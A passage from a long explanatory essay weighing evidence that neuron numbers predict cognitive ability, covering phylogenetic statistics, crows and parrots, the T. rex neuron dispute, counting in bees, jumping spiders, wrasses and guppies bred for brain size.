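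*Numbers of neurons as biological correlates of cognitive capability* (Herculano-Houzel, 2017) compared the cylinder scores from both studies with the number of pallial neurons instead of brain volume. Crows have small brains but about as many of these neurons as monkeys, so on this measure they followed roughly the same trend as primates. The fit was rough, but one measure now covered both birds and mammals, whose lineages separated more than 300 million years ago.

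Her group made a similar argument for carnivores in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017). They cite a study in which zoo carnivores tried to open a latched box of food. Species with larger brains relative to their bodies did better, and species with larger brains in absolute terms also tended to do better. But bears don't fit the argument well. They were the most successful family, opening the box in about 70% of cases, yet the brown bear whose neurons the group counted had no more cortical neurons than a cat. Perhaps strength helped the bears, or that brown bear was unusual.

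### Why related species are not independent evidence

Suppose researchers test three species of mouse and three species of small monkey. The numbers here are invented:

| Species | Cortical neurons (millions) | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse A | 10 | 31 |
| Mouse B | 20 | 28 |
| Mouse C | 30 | 31 |
| Monkey A | 110 | 71 |
| Monkey B | 120 | 68 |
| Monkey C | 130 | 71 |

Across all six species, the correlation between neurons and scores is 0.98. If the species were independent, chance would produce a correlation this strong less than once in a thousand tries. But the correlation is zero within the mice and within the monkeys. The whole effect comes from the gap between the two groups, which may go back to a single ancestor of the monkeys that gained both neurons and ability. That ancestor may also have gained sharper eyesight, grasping hands or a longer childhood, any of which would predict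 the scores equally well.

Phylogenetic regression corrects for this by using the family tree. Its simplest form assumes that traits change in small random steps along each branch, so two species that share 90% of their history should have similar traits even if neuron number and test scores are unrelated. The method therefore gives less weight to similarities between close relatives and more to their differences, which must have arisen since they split. If the species in each invented group share 90% of their history and the two groups share none, the three monkey species provide barely more information about their group's average than one would. The correlation across the six species then falls from 0.98 to 0.71. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in nine, so these data would be only weak evidence of a link.

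Researchers usually let the data decide how much correction to apply. They estimate a number called lambda (λ), which is 0 if relatedness makes no difference and 1 if species resemble one another as closely as the tree predicts:

expected similarity = λ × similarity from the tree + (1 − λ) × no similarity between species

Herculano-Houzel's 2017 analysis did not include this correction, as Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*. They are her opponents in a dispute about dinosaurs, but their criticism is sound. Her sample contained many primates and a few crows, so it had fewer independent cases than species.

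*Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that this correction can't justify comparing groups whose brains are organised differently, such as carnivores and monkeys, and that researchers should analyse each group separately. Separate analyses are safer, but they rule out comparing crows with apes, where neuron number has its main advantage over brain size.

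### Studies that start from neuron counts

*Neuron numbers link innovativeness with both absolute and relative brain size* (Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 111 bird species, those with more pallial neurons were more likely to innovate. The study used records of wild birds eating a new food or getting food in a new way, not laboratory tests. There were more than 4,400 of these records, according to ScienceAlert's *These are the traits that make some birds smarter than others*. Caspar and colleagues know of no other study of neuron number and cognition that combines measured neuron counts with phylogenetic statistics.

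Studying innovations in the wild avoids some problems of laboratory tests, because nobody has to design an apparatus that suits both a sparrow and a parrot. But birdwatchers have to notice the behaviour and write it up, and a bird that eats almost anything has more chances to be seen doing something new. The study also cannot neatly separate neuron number from older measures, since birds with more pallial neurons have larger brains in both absolute and relative terms. Sol and colleagues think this is one reason for the long argument about which kind of brain size matters. Adding many neurons to the pallium makes a bird's brain larger by either measure.

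In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (2022), Felix Ströckens and colleagues compared the number of neurons in different brain regions of members of the crow family, chickens, pigeons and ostriches. Crows had far more pallial neurons than chickens or pigeons, but about as many as ostriches, which have the largest brains of any bird. However, crows had about twice as many neurons as ostriches in the mesopallium and nidopallium, two largely associative regions.

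If the total number of neurons in the pallium determined intelligence, ostriches should be about as clever as crows, and few people believe they are. But researchers have rarely given ostriches the same tests as crows, so Ströckens and colleagues had to rely largely on the birds' reputations. Their result also narrows the hypothesis, which Herculano-Houzel had already narrowed from the cortex and cerebellum together to the cortex alone. Each narrowing makes the hypothesis fit the known cases better but leaves fewer neuron counts to test it with.

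*The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* (Bryer, Koopman and colleagues, 2022) measured how precisely animals compare quantities, pooling 49 studies of 672 animals from 33 species of birds and mammals. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses between two amounts of food or learns to touch the larger of two sets of dots.

The measure of precision is the Weber fraction, w. The model assumes that an animal represents a number n with random error whose standard deviation is w times n, so larger numbers are fuzzier. For two numbers a and b, with b the larger, the chance of choosing correctly is

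Φ((b − a) ÷ (w × √(a² + b²)))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. An animal with a Weber fraction of 0.2 that compares 10 items with 12 is right about 74% of the time. At 0.5 it is right 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. A smaller Weber fraction therefore means better performance.

Bryer and colleagues found that, after accounting for relatedness between species, cortical neuron density and a general cognitive score were the strongest predictors of precision. Neuron density in the cerebellum also had an effect, but not when the model included only the 15 primate species. The number of neurons in the cerebellum had no effect across all 33 species, and they did not identify the number in the cortex as a predictor.

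At first sight this is bad news for neuron number, but the comparison was not a fair one. Bryer and colleagues could find measured counts for only 12 species. For the remaining primates they calculated the number of cortical neurons from brain mass:

cortical neurons = 37.8 million × (brain mass in grams)^0.891

A neuron count calculated from brain mass contains no information that brain mass lacks. On the logarithmic scale that the analysis used, the count is brain mass multiplied by a constant and shifted, so no regression on those primates could show that neuron count predicts precision better than brain mass does. Bryer and colleagues avoided this problem for density by using only measured values, but this left them with fewer species. The density effect came from primates and birds, which have unusually dense brains but also share many other traits, such as good eyesight. The effect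 is an interesting lead, but it comes from a small sample and concerns only one ability.

Other studies have an even weaker connection to neurons. In the dinosaur dispute, a team of Caspar's critics led by Jensen cited 16 articles as evidence that forebrain neuron numbers are closely tied to cognition. According to Caspar and colleagues, none of the 16 deals directly with neuron counts. Most measured the size of brains or brain regions, and many emphasised relative size, the kind of measure that neuron counts are supposed to replace.

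### Parrots and the cylinder task

Parrots have at least as many pallial neurons as crows, and they do well on many difficult problems. So Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, predicted that parrots would match crows and apes on the cylinder task. They tested 38 birds from four species.

The parrots were right in 45% of trials, against an average of 96% for ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws. Species averages ranged from 33% in blue-headed macaws to 59% in great green macaws. MacLean's team had earlier tested one other parrot species, the orange-winged amazon, which scored 51%.

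The scoring rule may have understated some parrots' self-control, because it counts any touch of the cylinder as a mistake and parrots like to explore objects with their beaks. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food as mistakes, the great green macaws' score rose to 77% and the average for all four species rose to 57%. All the great green macaws' mistakes in the last five trials were touches away from the food, so these birds had probably learned the solution and were playing or bored. But the African grey parrots scored about 35% under either rule. They were only a year old, which may have lowered their score, since human babies and infant monkeys also struggle to reach around transparent barriers.

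Parrots also improved quickly over the ten trials, and song sparrows in another study became perfect after about 50 trials. An average over ten trials may therefore measure how fast a species learns about transparent cylinders as well as how well it restrains itself. Neuron number alone hardly explains the best scores, because *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird with a far smaller brain than a raven's performed strongly.

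Kabadayi and colleagues conclude that either neuron number is a poor predictor among birds or the cylinder task is a poor test. The parrots' low scores can reasonably be blamed on the task, but Herculano-Houzel's 2017 analysis used scores from the same task. If the task is a poor test of macaws, the agreement between scores and neuron counts in crows and apes is also weaker evidence for her case.

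There are other reasons to doubt that the task measures a general ability. Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objects that MacLean's two tests cover only one form of behaviour and shed little light on the evolution of self-control. In the fuller sense, self-control means giving up a small reward now for a better one later. Parrots can do very well at this, but how long the same species waits depends on the procedure. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes an African grey called Griffin who sometimes waited 15 minutes for a larger number of nuts. When an experimenter instead kept adding food to a pile and stopped as soon as the bird began to eat, African greys waited no more than three seconds.

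*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the A-not-B scores and finds that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance. Performance rose with brain size among monkeys and apes, but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). The groups that did not beat chance were small, with three species of birds and six of lemurs and their relatives, so the reanalysis could have missed a modest ability. Still, a correlation found only in monkeys and apes is weak evidence for a rule about vertebrates.

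### The problem of body mass

Larger animals generally have more neurons. Caspar and colleagues calculated how strong this relationship is, using phylogenetic regression on the logarithms of body mass and of the number of neurons in the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain made up of the pallium and some deeper structures.

| Group | Variation in neuron number that body mass explains |
|---|---|
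| Mammals | 78–82% |
| Primates | about 90% |
| Birds | 60% |
| Parrots and songbirds | about 88% |

Because neuron number rises with body mass, it is hard to tell whether neurons or something else about large animals accounts for better scores. If body mass explains 90% of the variation in neuron number among primates, only the remaining 10% can separate the two. A primate study would then need about ten times as many species to estimate the effect of neurons as precisely as if neuron number were unrelated to body mass. Too few primate species have had their neurons counted for that. Birds as a whole are better suited to such a study, because body mass explains 60% of their variation in neuron number, and the study would need only two and a half times as many species.

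Caspar and colleagues suspect that many of the extra neurons in large animals deal with sensing and moving a larger body. They cite southern elephant seals, whose brains average 1,431 grams in males and 899 in females. Males are also several times heavier, which seems a better explanation for their larger brains than superior intelligence. But Sol and colleagues describe another way body size and cognition could be linked. Large animals tend to live longer, and longer-lived animals gain more from collecting information and learning. A large body would then be part of the reason a species evolved a capable brain, and correcting for body mass would remove some of the effect researchers want to find.

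Herculano-Houzel replies that body mass is a poor guide to neuron number across groups. A crow has vastly more forebrain neurons than a lizard of the same weight, and it also behaves more flexibly. Caspar and colleagues accept the difference in neurons but say that every species, including people and ravens, has roughly the number expected for its body mass and group. But their graph covers such a wide range of sizes that large differences between species can look small. For example, a person weighs about half as much as a gorilla but has nearly twice as many cortical neurons.

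The two sides are partly making different comparisons, and both comparisons have a weakness. Within a group such as primates, there are many species to compare, but neuron number and body mass rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Between groups, animals of the same body mass can have different numbers of neurons, but the relationship between brain size and neuron number changed greatly only about four times in the history of reptiles, birds and mammals. Four events are little evidence for a general law, particularly since birds and mammals also differ from reptiles in many other ways, including body temperature and parental care.

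### Do the tests share a scale?

Some abilities show no obvious relation to brain size or neuron number. In delayed matching-to-sample, an animal sees a picture or object, waits, then has to choose the one that matches. Broom (2025), in *One Biology and the Status of Humans*, cites a review by Lind and colleagues that compared mammals, birds and bees on this task. They found no evidence of species differences in how long memories last, and monkeys and apes were no better than the rest. Broom also cites a review by Hahn and Rose that found comparable working memory in very different species.

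Broom wants to show that humans are less special than we tend to think, and "no evidence of a difference" between species does not establish that they perform equally well. Laboratories train animals for different lengths of time and reward them differently, which could hide a real difference. Holding one item in memory may need few neurons, while comparing several may need many. If so, supporters of the claim that neuron number predicts cognitive ability must limit it to certain abilities, which they should name in advance.

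Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think the search for a single measure is a mistake. They compare it to arguing over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders best captures how engines work. Either might correlate with acceleration, but neither explains much about the difference between a car engine and an aircraft engine. They argue that the problem is worse for intelligence than for acceleration, because intelligence is an abstraction drawn from what humans happen to be good at.

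Barton and Barrett mainly argue that thinking cannot be separated from sensing and moving. Human babies of a certain age fail the A-not-B task, and researchers used to think this was because they had no stable concept of an object. But a baby that fails can pass if experimenters attach weights to its arms during part of the test, or stand it up instead of sitting it down. If a change of posture can make a baby pass, the same test may be measuring bodies as well as minds when it compares an elephant with a lemur. Barton and Barrett also describe an experiment in which three primate species watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and their responses depended on how opposable their thumbs were.

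This is a strong objection to treating any single score as a measure of intelligence, but it is less damaging to a modest statistical claim. Deaner's general score, for instance, combined many tasks with different physical demands, and some primate genera still did better than others across these tasks. A quirk of one apparatus is unlikely to explain this difference, although eyesight, hands and willingness to work with humans could affect many tasks at once.

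Andrew Barron and Faelan Mourmourakis take a position between these two in *The relationship between cognition and brain size or neuron number* (2024). They accept that neuron number correlates with particular abilities, but they find the correlations very noisy. They also argue that the correlations get weaker as researchers include a wider variety of animals. If a general law held, we would expect the opposite, because a wider range of neuron numbers should normally make a real effect easier to see. Their explanation is that cognition depends on how a network is arranged, so the same number of extra neurons can have different effects in different brains. Caspar and colleagues share the general conclusion but criticise Barron and Mourmourakis for using doubtful methods to reconstruct many of the neuron numbers in their dataset, which may account for some of the noise.

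### The case of *Tyrannosaurus rex*

In *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2023), Herculano-Houzel applied her theory to extinct animals, which can't be given cognitive tests. She argued that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had over three billion neurons in its telencephalon, about as many as a baboon. Theropods are the group of mostly meat-eating dinosaurs from which birds descend.

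She estimated each dinosaur's brain mass from the volume of the cavity that held the brain, measured in scans of fossil skulls. She then compared brain mass with body mass to decide whether each dinosaur followed the pattern of living birds or living reptiles. *T. rex* seemed to fit the birds, so she used the scaling rule for birds to estimate its number of neurons from its brain mass. She inferred from this number that large theropods had flexible, primate-like cognition, and she raised the possibility of tool use.

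In 2024, Caspar and colleagues challenged nearly every step of this reasoning. The brain of a living crocodile leaves much of its skull cavity empty, and they thought the same was probably true of many dinosaurs. Nobody has a sample of *T. rex* brain tissue, so its neuron density is a guess. Errors in brain size and neuron density multiply, so if the brain filled half the cavity instead of all of it, and its neurons were a fifth as dense as a bird's, an estimate of three billion neurons would shrink to 300 million. Caspar and colleagues also argued that even a correct count would not show that a dinosaur behaved like a monkey.

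In 2025 Jensen and colleagues criticised Caspar's team but agreed with much of what it had said. Like Herculano-Houzel, they think the number of neurons in the telencephalon is the best brain measure of cognitive ability in living birds and mammals. But they agree with Caspar's team that nobody can reliably estimate that number for *T. rex*. They describe the animal's cognition as simply "*T. rex*-like", and Caspar and colleagues reply that nobody had denied this.

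Jensen and colleagues also drew on the endothermic brain hypothesis. Endotherms, such as birds and mammals, keep warm by burning a lot of energy, so they need much more food than a reptile of the same size. According to the hypothesis, this need favoured larger brains with denser neurons, which let the animals plan their search for food by mentally simulating it. If *T. rex* was an endotherm, it may have had some of the same abilities, whatever its exact neuron count.

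Caspar and colleagues looked for this pattern in fossils and mostly failed to find it. Several lines of evidence suggest theropods were already endotherms in the Triassic, over 200 million years ago. Yet some theropod lineages kept small, reptile-like brains for about 150 million years after that. The same seems to be true of long-necked dinosaurs and several groups of marine reptiles. Some fish that are not endotherms also have densely packed neurons. The signs of endothermy in fossils are open to dispute, so this does not refute the hypothesis, but it leaves little reason to infer that *T. rex* had a birdlike mind from the fact that it was warm-blooded.

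In 2024 Caspar's team argued against Herculano-Houzel that whales have more cortical neurons than people without being more intelligent. They withdrew this argument after the low count for the minke whale appeared. They still maintain that a high count in *T. rex* would need no special explanation, because an animal weighing several tonnes should have many neurons anyway.

Even a perfect neuron count would reveal little on its own, as living animals show. A young giraffe, a rhesus macaque and a blue-and-yellow macaw all have just under two billion neurons in the cortex or pallium. Giraffes have had far fewer cognitive tests than macaques, so the three might still get similar scores on some fair test of reasoning. But a palaeontologist who knew only the number could not work out that one of these animals browses on trees, one lives in a troop with a strict hierarchy and one can imitate human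 speech.

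## What animals with very few neurons can do

A honeybee's brain has just under a million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a rhesus macaque's cortex. If a bee can do a task that seemed to require a large brain, a high neuron count is not necessary for that task. One well-controlled case is enough to show this, without statistical comparisons across species.

A bee that solves a problem shows only that the problem doesn't require many neurons. The bee may still take longer than a monkey, solve fewer kinds of problem, or fail when the problem changes slightly, and neuron number could matter for all of these. The bee may also have found an easier way to get the reward than the one the experimenters had in mind, and this possibility has turned out to be important.

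### Number in bees

In 2018 Scarlett Howard and colleagues reported that honeybees could learn to choose the card with fewer shapes. The bees then tended to prefer an empty card to one with shapes, as if they understood zero. For *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (2021), MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues trained 20 honeybees with the same set of cards. Half the bees found sugar water at the cards with more shapes and bitter quinine at the cards with fewer, and the other half found the reverse. After about 41 choices, the bees were choosing correctly 80% of the time, and they then scored 71% with a shape they had not seen in training.

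Every card had the same total area of black, so the bees could not choose by area. But four small squares with the same total area as one large square have twice its total edge, and they make the pattern switch more often between dark and light. The team therefore ran two more tests. In one, every card had two shapes, but some cards had more edge. Bees choosing by number should have had no preference, but about two thirds of the choices followed the amount of edge. In the other test, the cards with two shapes had more edge than the cards with three, and only 37% of choices followed number.

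MaBouDi's team then simulated a nine-neuron network that received no information about number. Seven neurons responded to how finely a pattern alternated between dark and light, one combined their signals into a decision, and one signalled reward and adjusted the connections. The network reproduced the choices in the 2018 experiment, including the preference for the empty card, which has no edges. Other animals, including monkeys and birds, may also have relied on visual cues like these rather than number in number tests.

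*Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* (MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues, 2020) had reached a more favourable conclusion about bumblebees. The team trained 40 bees to tell one shape from three, or two from four. Most groups still chose correctly when the size, shape or colour of the items changed, and in the size test the pattern with more items had less total colour. These controls are useful, but only two of the four groups clearly applied a "more" or "fewer" rule to numbers they had not trained on. In 2021, MaBouDi and colleagues wrote that they had found no study of any animal that tested every non-numerical cue.

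In the bumblebee experiment, the bees hovered over the shapes in a pattern one after another and took longer when there were more of them. Less than 1% of the time, they went back to a shape they had already inspected. People, by contrast, can see at a glance whether a card has two or three dots.

### A counting circuit with four units

Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, asked how much circuitry a bee would need if it inspected items one at a time. A bee that has learned to choose two shapes over four flies up to a card with four shapes, passes over them at a distance of one or two centimetres, and leaves without trying to feed. At a card with two shapes, it inspects both and lands. To an observer, it seems to count the shapes and compare the total with a number it remembers.

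The simulated circuit does something simpler. At such a short distance the bee sees a patch only about two centimetres wide, so its view is like a spotlight moving across the card. The four units work as follows:

1. The brightness unit responds whenever the view changes between dark and light.
2. The brightness memory receives a strong signal from the brightness unit, so any recent change keeps it close to its maximum.
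3. The counting memory receives a weak signal from the brightness unit, so it rises a little with each change.
4. The evaluation unit subtracts the counting memory from the brightness memory.

Suppose the brightness memory stays at 1 and each change adds 0.03 to the counting memory. These numbers are invented, and the full model also lets both memories fade over time. Flying onto a shape and off again makes two changes.

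| Shapes passed | Changes in brightness | Counting memory | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Under Vasas and Chittka's rule, the bee leaves if the evaluation falls below about 0.8 and lands if it finishes the inspection first. With these numbers, a bee would leave on reaching the fourth shape, when the evaluation drops to 0.79. Reversing the rule makes it choose the larger number instead. The circuit contains no whole numbers and never compares two cards, but it gives an empty card the highest score and separates two numbers more reliably when they are further apart, as real bees do.

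According to *Counting insects*, an earlier model that took in up to five items at a glance had 530 units. Inspecting the items one at a time therefore saves hundreds of units but takes longer. The saving is smaller than it looks, because the rest of the bee's brain has to find the shapes, steer the bee over each one once and remember which ones it has visited. Vasas and Chittka accept that nobody fully understands how bees do this. They also expect a real counting circuit to need tens of neurons, because real neurons are noisy.

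The model shows that such a circuit would be enough, but not that bees have one. Vasas and Chittka set the strengths of the connections by hand, so the model doesn't explain how a bee would learn them. The nine-neuron network also reproduces the 2018 results without using number, so those results can't show which circuit, if either, is right, though new experiments might. If the four-unit model is correct, a delay in the middle of an inspection should make a bee underestimate the number, because its memory fades, and bees should be unable to learn to pick the middle of three numbers.

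Vasas and Chittka describe a similar shortcut in a test of spatial concepts. Honeybees can learn to choose patterns in which one shape is above a reference shape. Video of their flight paths suggests that they do this by inspecting only the bottom of the pattern. If the reference shape is there, the other shape must be above it, so the bees may not need the concept of "above" that the task seems to require.

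### Puzzle boxes

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees boxes containing sugar water. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab, which turned a transparent lid. Moving the blue tab earned no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and the third for 24, but no bee opened a box. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) reported that some bees had opened an easier box, which needed only one push, without help.

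The team then trained some bees as demonstrators. Training took about two days per bee and worked only when the team put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Fifteen untrained bees each foraged alongside a demonstrator for up to 13 hours in total, and five learned to open the box. These five had never received a reward for moving the blue tab, and they had spent far less time with the boxes than the colonies that failed. Bridges and colleagues believe this is the first evidence that any non-human animal can learn something from others that is too difficult to discover alone.

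The five bees may have learned something simpler than a sequence of two steps. All of them had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned to open the box. This could be luck, since five successes distributed at random among the 15 bees would all fall among the ten that watched squeezing about 8% of the time. But squeezing almost merges the two steps into one, and a bee that follows close behind a demonstrator squeezes through as well. It could then link that movement with the sugar without understanding what the blue tab does. The comparison with colonies that had no demonstrators shows that the bees succeeded because of social learning, but not that they grasped a two-step plan.

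More recently, researchers gave untrained bumblebees a ball and an artificial flower that was out of reach. The bees worked out how to use the ball like a ladder, according to Garcia de Jesús (2026, *Bumblebees can solve problems on their own*), though some of their solutions amounted to cheating, according to Kovac (2026, *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*). A bee might climb onto a ball by accident, find sugar and repeat what it did, so the best evidence of problem solving would be a bee that moved the ball to the right place before its first success.

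### Jumping spiders that plan a route

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, and their brains are probably much smaller than a bee's. Nobody has counted their neurons, but *Miniaturization does not change conserved spider anatomy* puts the entire central nervous system of a much larger spider at about 100,000 cells.

*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a *Portia* spider stood on a tower and could see two boxes, each at the end of its own walkway. One box held lures made from dead spiders and the other held pieces of leaf. Water surrounded the apparatus, and *Portia* avoids getting wet, so the spider had to climb down and walk away from the lures to reach the start of the walkway that led to them. The experimenters emptied both boxes once the spider left the tower, but 251 spiders still chose that walkway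 and only 15 chose the other.

This experiment has good controls. The spiders could not follow the sight of their prey, and each had only one trial, so they could not learn by trial and error. They must have remembered something from the tower, but it need not have been a map, because remembering where the correct path started would have been enough. In a similar experiment with 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, described in *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, the spiders seemed to fix on the start of the correct path as they climbed down.

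*Portia* can also keep track of small numbers. Cross and colleagues report that spiders were less likely to finish a detour if one prey item had become two, or two had become three, while the prey was out of sight. The spiders did not seem to notice when three became four or six. Changing the size or arrangement of the prey without changing its number made no clear difference, so a simple visual cue is less likely to explain this result than the honeybee result.

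*Portia* takes detours when it hunts, so its skill at them might be a narrow specialisation. To test this, experimenters put spiders on a small island in a tray of water. A spider could try to leave by leaping or by swimming, and the experimenters chose in advance which would work. They used a scoop to make waves that pushed the spider forward if it used that method and back if it used the other. Seven species tended to repeat a method that worked and abandon one that failed. All seven hunt by plucking other spiders' webs and adjusting the signals by trial and error. Two related species that are not known to hunt this way showed no sign of solving the problem.

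So these spiders can apply a skill that probably evolved for hunting to a problem they do not normally meet in nature. But repeating what works and dropping what fails is a simple rule, and success on one unfamiliar problem is weak evidence of broad flexibility.

Paper wasps can work out that A beats C after learning that A beats B and B beats C, while honeybees fail at this, according to Macchinizzi, Felisatti and Rugani (2025), in *The Social Relevance of Numbers*. Paper wasps, unlike honeybees, have dominance hierarchies, which may explain the difference better than neuron number does. But insects can also learn to solve problems that their species didn't evolve to solve. Bumblebees can learn to choose between lights by how long they flash, a cue that *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* describes as absent from their natural environment.

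### What extra neurons might add

Small brains can do all this, so it is not obvious why any animal needs a large one. In *Are bigger brains better?*, Chittka and Niven (2009) argue that large animals need larger neurons for basic physical reasons, and that large brains contain many copies of the same circuits, which add precision, detail, storage and parallel processing. For example, averaging 100 copies of a noisy circuit reduces its random error tenfold if the errors are independent. Chittka and Niven doubt that these gains produce new kinds of behaviour, and suggest that how circuits divide up tasks and connect with one another may matter more. Chittka compared many large brains to bigger hard drives in an interview with Live Science (*Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*).

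This is persuasive for vision. A person recognises three dots at once, whereas a bee has to visit them, and *Portia* often takes a minute or more to respond to what it sees. It is less persuasive for reasoning, because an animal may need more storage to solve a problem at all. A hard matrix puzzle requires keeping several relations in mind at once, and an animal that can hold only one can't compensate by working slowly. Cross and colleagues also mention a proposal that primate brains rely partly on loops between huge populations of neurons, which a spider's brain has no room for. If that is right, some large brains work differently from small ones.

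### Wrasses and octopuses

Some wrasses, a family of mostly reef-dwelling fish, use rocks or coral as anvils. They carry a shellfish in their jaws to the anvil and slam it against the surface until it breaks. In *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024) counted brain cells in 11 species of fish using the isotropic fractionator. One tool-using wrasse, *Choerodon anchorago*, averaged 185 million cells. This count includes cells other than neurons, so the fish must have less than a sixth as many neurons in its whole brain as a raven has in its pallium alone.

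The telencephalon, which includes the pallium, made up 24% of brain mass in three wrasse species and 15% in the other fish, but its share of the brain's cells was not significantly higher. The extra mass seems to consist of nerve fibres. Thick tracts connect the wrasses' pallium to the inferior lobe, a structure that land vertebrates lack. These tracts were not visible in trout, whose brains weigh about the same as those of the wrasse *Choerodon anchorago*.

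This fits Chittka and Niven's suggestion that connections matter more than size, but the evidence is limited. The three wrasses are close relatives, and one of them, the cleaner wrasse, is better known for seeming to recognise itself in a mirror than for using tools. Cichlids have smaller versions of the same tracts, and nobody has seen them use tools. Estienne and colleagues could not measure the tracts precisely, and they acknowledge that anvil use might be a fixed routine that needs little reasoning. However, some captive wrasses use an anvil to break up large food pellets, so the behaviour is at least somewhat flexible.

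An octopus has about half a billion neurons, roughly as many as a dog has in its cortex, but most of them are in its arms. Whether it ranks as an animal with many neurons therefore depends on whether the arm neurons are included, much as the elephant's rank depends on whether its cerebellum is included. Octopuses also have no pallium, so the number of pallial neurons, the measure that seems to work best in birds and mammals, does not apply to them.

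Kiran Basava and colleagues recently compared brain size across 79 species of cephalopod, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Species that live on the sea floor and in shallower water tended to have larger brains, while social behaviour did not explain the differences (Cockerill, 2026, *Octopus Brains Defy a Long-Held Rule About Why Animals Evolve Intelligence*). This counts against the social brain hypothesis, the idea that large brains evolved to manage life in complex groups, as a general rule for all animals. Basava's team prefers the view that large brains evolve where storing and using information is useful, whether an animal learns it alone or from others. But the study compared brain size, not neuron number or problem solving. A shallow-water octopus might need its larger brain mainly to control its arms and match its skin to a cluttered background.

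## Breeding experiments and differences between animals of one species

Species that differ in neuron number, such as monkeys and mice, also differ in many other ways, which makes the effect of neuron number hard to isolate. Animals of one species, such as guppies, differ far less and can take the same test in the same tank for the same food. Researchers can also breed or raise them to have different brains and then see whether their behaviour differs.

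The drawback is that animals of one species have similar numbers of neurons. A rhesus macaque has about 170 times as many cortical neurons as a mouse, or more than seven doublings. Among 19 mice in one study, the animal with the most cortical neurons had 1.8 times as many as the one with the fewest, less than one doubling. If each doubling raised a test score by five points, the macaque would score 37 points higher than the mouse, but those two mice would differ by only four. Ordinary differences in hunger or nervousness could hide a difference that small.

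### Guppies bred for brain size

At Stockholm University, Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brain mass relative to body size. They couldn't weigh the brain of a living fish, so they let pairs breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They kept the young of the pairs with the largest or smallest relative brain mass. They bred three lines for larger brains and three for smaller ones.

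Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, used the isotropic fractionator to count neurons in 53 female guppies from the fifth generation of lines bred for large or small brains. A guppy has about 4.3 million neurons. Females from the large-brained lines had brains about 15.4% heavier than those from the small-brained lines and 11.9% more neurons, including more in the telencephalon. Neuron density was similar, so the larger brains were roughly scaled-up versions of the smaller ones.

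In earlier cognitive tests of fish from these lines, large-brained females were better at learning which number of symbols led to food, and large-brained males were quicker to learn a maze with a female at the end. Large-brained females were also better at telling attractive males from unattractive ones, and brain size affected how females dealt with predators. Visual acuity did not differ between the lines, so sharper eyesight doesn't explain the results.

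Marhounová and colleagues propose that the extra neurons produced these advantages. They may be right, but the large-brained fish also had heavier brains, more non-neuronal cells in the telencephalon, and presumably more synapses. In 2013 the Stockholm team reported that these fish also had smaller guts and fewer young. A smaller gut might make a fish more or less hungry, and either could affect how hard it works for a food reward.

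The lines could also differ by chance, because small captive populations drift apart genetically even in traits that nobody selects. If a trait had nothing to do with brain size, all three large-brained lines would still outscore all three small-brained lines one time in 20. Breeding more lines would reduce this risk, but testing more fish from the same six lines doesn't.

The cognitive gains have also been uneven. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned in 2013 whether the number test was good evidence of better cognition. In a later test, large-brained females were better than small-brained ones at reversal learning, but no better at learning the original colour discrimination. This could mean that extra neurons help mainly with harder tasks, or that the advantage is narrow. Among individual guppies, brain size relative to body size doesn't predict performance on either task, but the relative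 size of particular brain regions does. Females with a relatively large telencephalon do better at reversal, and those with a relatively large optic tectum, a visual area, do better at colour discrimination.

The size of the neuron difference gives a rough idea of how large the gains should be. An increase of 11.9% is about half a million neurons, or roughly one standard deviation among the guppies in the study. If neuron number correlates with ability at 0.3, about as strongly as some surveys find for brain volume and intelligence in people, and the link is causal, the two sets of lines should differ by about 0.3 standard deviations in their scores. Researchers would need about 175 fish in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A clear difference in a much smaller sample would suggest that neurons matter more in guppies, that selection also changed something else, or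 that the researchers were lucky.

### Mice

Ordinary variation between mice gives much less support to the idea. Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, dissolved the brains of 19 two-month-old male Swiss mice, a strain that is not inbred. The brains, excluding the olfactory bulbs, had between 38.9 and 63.6 million neurons. Heavier mice did not have more neurons, and the mass of a brain region was at best weakly related to its neuron count, with a correlation of 0.41 in the cortex. Even this correlation may be less reliable than it looks, because the analysis treated the left and right halves of each brain as separate data points. Mice with more neurons tended to have smaller cells, so the extra neurons did not necessarily make the brain heavier.

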